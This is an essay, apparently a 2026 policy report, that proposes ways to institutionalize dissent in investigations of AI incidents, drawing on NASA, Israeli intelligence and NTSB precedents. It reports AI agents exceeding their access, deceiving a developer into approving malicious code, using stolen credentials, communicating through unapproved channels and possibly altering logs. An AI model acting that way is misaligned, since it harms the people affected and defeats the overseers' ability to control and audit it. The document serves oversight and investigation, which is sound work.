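Anthropic published the fullest account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, on September 9, 2026. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company admitted that its strong claims in July about Claude's beliefs were "based solely on what Claude said it believed". This time researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts to see what they would do, questioned them outside the original setting, and examined their internal activity. One fault they found was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when that could cause harm. Fixing recklessness requires different training, whereas better-isolated tests would be the remedy if the model had only believed it was in a simulation.

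Anthropic's search for incidents had also been incomplete. It had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, and they missed a set from tests with internet access that contained a fourth break-in. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling files for an outside review by METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

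Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has gone further and published its own, conflicting interpretation of an incident. In AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI released separate investigations together in October. They agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test. Models that recognized the test may behave worse in ordinary use. AISI could dispute Anthropic's interpretation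 because it had run the tests and had its own records.

### Seven requirements

Several recent proposals describe what investigators of AI incidents should have. In July 2026 METR recommended that they be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For the deepest inquiries, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behavior changes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what developers should keep for investigators: activity logs, system documentation, and information about the tools the agent used. In September 2026 Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a federal board that could compel documents and testimony, according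 to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*.

These proposals are mostly about getting the facts. The Israeli and NASA cases are more useful for deciding what should happen when people have the same facts but disagree. In the table, an "inference" is a requirement drawn from those cases rather than from a published plan for AI.

| Requirement | Failure or success behind it | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs and the power to run tests | Columbia's engineers never got their pictures; tests settled the STS-119 valve dispute | Published proposals |
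| A say in how an incident is classified | NASA gave the foam strike of October 2002 a lower status | Inference, adapted from the Columbia board |
| Money and careers outside product teams | Shuttle programs paid the safety staff who checked them | Inference, adapted from the Columbia board |
| Triggers set in advance | Aman let its list of enemy actions that required a warning lapse | Published for opening an investigation; inference for incidents without harm |
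| A named decision-maker who must reply in writing | Nobody is known to have answered the Control Department's notes of September 2023 | Inference |
| A register that reopens old dissents when similar events recur | Kashi reviewed his unresolved issues every month, but the habit was his own | Inference |
| Protection for individuals who file | Siman-Tov's superior held back his papers | Partly in law; inference for disputes over interpretation |

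An investigator's level of access affects their conclusion as well as their confidence in it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) follows one incident through three levels of access: to the model and its training data, to its logs, and only to its inputs and outputs. Each level supports different conclusions. Anyone who interprets an incident, including the company, should therefore state what they could see. A dissent body would also need to run models the developer has withdrawn, such as the main one from the July break-in, in a sealed environment if necessary.

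A dissent body would need its own money for tests, so that it doesn't have to rely on the generosity of the companies it criticizes. METR took no payment for its July investigation but used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI, which also raised METR's processing limit tenfold. METR has since announced about $71 million in new commitments, partly for investigating incidents, so it could pay for more of its own tests, but it still can't buy access to an unreleased model.

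Triggers should describe what happened, because people will disagree about what an agent intended. A reasonable first list would include an agent gaining access its task did not require, agents communicating through an unapproved channel, any alteration of logs, and behavior that returns after a fix. General Wilson's 1975 condition about the harm from a mistaken estimate is also worth adding.

American aviation offers a model for the written reply. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes but can't order changes. Federal law gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to answer each of the board's recommendations in writing, and the board then grades the answers in public. After a collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, the board graded the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) answers to 11 of 33 recommendations "unacceptable" (Shepardson,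 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*). The FAA had not agreed to require a warning system that the board's chair said could have alerted the airline pilot 59 seconds before impact. The grades didn't force the FAA to act, but anyone can see where the board and the FAA still disagree.

A developer about to restart an experiment should answer the dissent body within a day or two. The reply should also name an observation that would change the decision-maker's mind, so that the register contains something that can be checked later. The dissent body could have a similarly modest role in classifying incidents, attaching a second label and keeping both on file until evidence settles which is right.

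Protection should cover anyone who reads the same transcript as their colleagues and honestly reaches a different conclusion, even if they turn out to be wrong and nobody has broken a rule.

### Three designs

| Design | Knowledge | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrarian team inside the developer | Same logs and colleagues as the engineers | Weak; leaders can ignore or disband it | Hours |
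| Authority that can hold a deployment or training run | Good if it has its own engineers | Depends on who pays and appoints it | A hold at once, an answer within days |
| Outside investigation board | Depends on legal powers; can compare companies | Strong | Weeks or months |

A contrarian team is the cheapest option to start. Its members should mostly write what they believe, as Israel's Control Department does in its shadow assessments, because readers discount an argument that someone was assigned to make. The team would notice a problem early and know whom to ask about it. But a manager in a hurry could read its memo and change nothing, which is roughly what seems to have happened in Aman.

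An authority with the power to hold a run can at least make the manager stop and answer. In July 2026, Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, DW reports. The bill would let federal authorities halt AI models, according to Lieu's office. A government may want that power in an emergency, but it is too blunt for a dispute about whether to rerun a test. A company officer who reports to the board of directors could hold one experiment for a day with little disruption. The officer's authority would have to cover training and internal tests as well as releases. As with NASA's technical authorities, an officer who shares the general complacency will sign off without objecting.

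An outside board doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. Arnold and Llerena want it to investigate only when clear triggers are met and to stay within the scope of the incident. A coalition of policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration for something more immediate, a government investigation supported by independent auditors (MacKenzie, *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*). Other proposals would give such a board more information. Moran's bill would require companies to report high-risk incidents to the federal government, according to PYMNTS. A proposed framework in Utah asks companies in the state's AI testing program to pledge to publish the findings of their investigations, according to StateScoop.

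European law has parts of this design. The AI Act requires developers to investigate serious incidents, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds no specific requirement for AI providers to report the results, though a code of practice goes further for developers of the most powerful models. The Act's panel of independent scientists can raise concerns, but *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the panel cannot itself compel access or require action on its findings.

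For the July incident, an internal authority would probably have helped most, because the decisions that mattered took place over about ten days. An outside board would be better at noticing that a company's interpretations of evidence always lean the same way. A company could combine the designs by having the contrarian team write the dissent, giving an officer the power to hold the run, and sending the outside board every dissent that management rejects. This combination is an inference from the cases, and nobody has tried it in AI.

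### One dissent, from first report to review

Suppose OpenAI had had such a team and such an officer in June 2026. The alert of June 27 would have met a trigger, and a search of the register would have turned up the message board of late May. After the crash of July 4, the team would have had two days to write up its case before the planned restart on July 7. The entry might have looked like this:

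| Part of the entry | Content on July 6 |
|---|---|
| First report | June 27: agents exchange messages through an unapproved channel. Similar event on file from late May. |
| Majority reading | A security fault. The service was open and agents wandered in. With the holes closed, no more than about 1% will try to reach one another. |
| Minority reading | A tendency of the agents. Those that can't finish a task will look for another channel, and at least 10% will try. |
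| Separating observation | Give 200 agents impossible tasks in a sealed copy of the test, with a few harmless shared services within reach. Count the agents that try to contact others. |
| Decision | The head of research delays the full restart until the trial ends. Eight or more attempts: no full-scale run until the service is isolated and staff have examined the training. Fewer than eight: restart with monitoring. |
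| Review | August 6, or before testing the next model, whichever comes first. |

Eight attempts is a good dividing line between these two predictions. If the true rate were 1%, 200 independent agents would produce eight or more attempts only about once in 1,000 trials. If it were 10%, they would produce fewer than eight about once in 2,000. If it were near 4%, the result would be close to eight, and both sides would have to admit they had guessed badly. These figures hold only if the agents really are isolated, since one successful message could prompt many more.

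Nobody ran this trial. But soon after the real restart, some agents set up a new message board, and more than 50 had joined within a few hours of its first message, so the trial would probably have favored the minority. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the outside researchers later took a similar view, that better security controls alone won't prevent a repeat.

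The trial would have been harder to design than it looks in hindsight. Only a small share of the agents used the board, so a random sample of 200 might have shown very little. The trial needs impossible tasks, and someone would have had to learn that by reading transcripts from the earlier episodes. The agents might also have behaved better if they had recognized a small, oddly tempting setup as a test. A result below eight would have justified restarting, but not closing the investigation.

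### Where the analogy fails

NASA flew the shuttle 135 times in thirty years, few enough flights to hold a readiness review before each one. A single AI test can involve tens of thousands of agents, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. A dissent body could not hold such a review for every incident. It would have to group similar incidents and focus on new kinds of incident and on repeats.

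A developer that has kept the model can restart it from the same point a thousand times, which also helps a dissenter. The kind of dispute that took NASA years could sometimes be settled in an afternoon. This speed is the best reason to think that institutionalized dissent could work better in AI than it has elsewhere.

AI systems also change quickly. The shuttle's foam problem lasted for decades, whereas a developer may replace a model before a dispute about it is settled. The new model often comes from similar training and may have the same tendency, so the objection may still apply even if managers say it is out of date. Staff should therefore file dissents by behavior rather than by model name, and check them again when a new model arrives.

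Developers hold nearly all the evidence, as Aman did in 1973, but outsiders can gather some of their own. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searches publicly available material for cases of AI systems covertly pursuing their own goals. This approach suits models that the public uses, but it can't cover an internal research model like the one in July until something goes wrong badly enough for a victim to notice.

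The most serious difference from NASA's case is that AI agents, unlike a heat shield, can mislead the people who inspect them. Intelligence work is a closer comparison, because Egypt and Hamas both tried to look harmless. AI agents can also interfere with the records investigators use. OpenAI has said that by July 19 agents had gained administrator access to the system that held their message board, and staff copied the messages for investigators the next day. METR thinks agents are unlikely to have altered the messages but can't rule it out. In October METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure. A dissent body would need logs stored where the agents can't reach them, and it should treat a model's account of its own motives as one piece of evidence among others.

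### False alarms, secrecy, delay and ritual

Alarming interpretations of AI incidents will probably be wrong most of the time. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that when researchers have looked closely at worrying behavior in AI models, they have largely found benign explanations. If a dissent body blamed misalignment every time, people would soon stop reading its dissents, as the likelihood ratios for the quarrelsome office showed. It can avoid some of this loss of attention by usually asking for a test rather than a halt, and by arguing for the harmless explanation when a company has overreacted. If its register contained few dissents arguing for harmless explanations, that would suggest the staff had acquired a fixed assumption of their own.

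Companies have better grounds for objecting to the disclosure of confidential information. A full account of an incident may help competitors or attackers, and *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database* also reports a concern that broad reporting mandates would increase compliance costs and the risk of lawsuits. Arnold and Llerena propose legal protection for some confidential information. Federal law already keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages, and Congress could do the same for an AI board. The board could then publish both readings and the decision without the details of how the model works.

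Companies have sometimes accepted critics they can't control. The four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had no right to approve it. Anthropic could veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but they expect different terms for later reviews after the company's announcement about independent evaluators.

To limit delay, a hold should stay in place until the manager named as decision-maker signs a reasoned reply, which they could do at any time. This would work better than a fixed time limit, which a manager could wait out without replying, or a rule that only the dissenter can lift the hold, which would let one stubborn person stop the company. The manager would control the length of the delay, and a confident one could end it in an hour. A reckless manager could still go ahead, but the reasons would be on file under their name.

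An outside board couldn't move that fast, though it might handle more cases than its size suggests. The NTSB had 416 employees in September 2025, according to its *FY2027 Budget Submission*, and leads or supports more than 1,000 domestic investigations. Most of those investigations presumably need much less work than the Washington collision.

The hardest objection to answer is that the procedure could become a ritual, because a company can meet all seven requirements on paper. Managers could write replies with no substance, and the register could fill up with entries that nobody reads. To check for this, an inspector could count each year the dissents that led to a test, those that changed a decision, and those that staff reopened after a similar event. If all three numbers were zero at a company with hundreds of incidents, the procedure would almost certainly be for show. High numbers would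 be weaker evidence that the procedure works, since a company can order tests it doesn't need.

### Could AI systems be the dissenters?

No human team can read millions of transcripts, so AI systems will have to review much of this material. METR says its July investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI systems. But those systems made mistakes that METR thinks a reasonable human researcher would mostly have avoided, such as overlooking a large amount of data and reporting differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.

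One episode suggests that such a reviewer might dissent poorly. An agent in the attack used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a harmless-sounding description. Two AI reviewers, which shared a model with some of the attackers, examined the episode. The first wrote it up without clearly saying that the agent's action was malicious and deceptive. When METR had the second look again, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

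Adding reviewers helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose one AI reviewer misses 30% of real problems. A second with unrelated blind spots would miss 30% of those, so 9% would get past both. If the second is a copy of the first and misses 80% of what the first missed, 24% would get past both. These rates are invented, but a developer could measure real ones by hiding transcripts of known incidents among ordinary ones and recording which ones each reviewer misses. A model from another company might do better than a second copy, though similar training could give it some of the same blind spots.

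If an AI reviewer shares the errors of the model under review, its lack of objections is therefore very weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Its specific findings are still useful if a person can check them against the transcript, so AI systems could supply many of the findings that dissenters use. Someone who has checked a finding and agrees with it should then file it under their own name, because managers may ignore an objection from a machine, as the senior group members did in the 2026 experiment.
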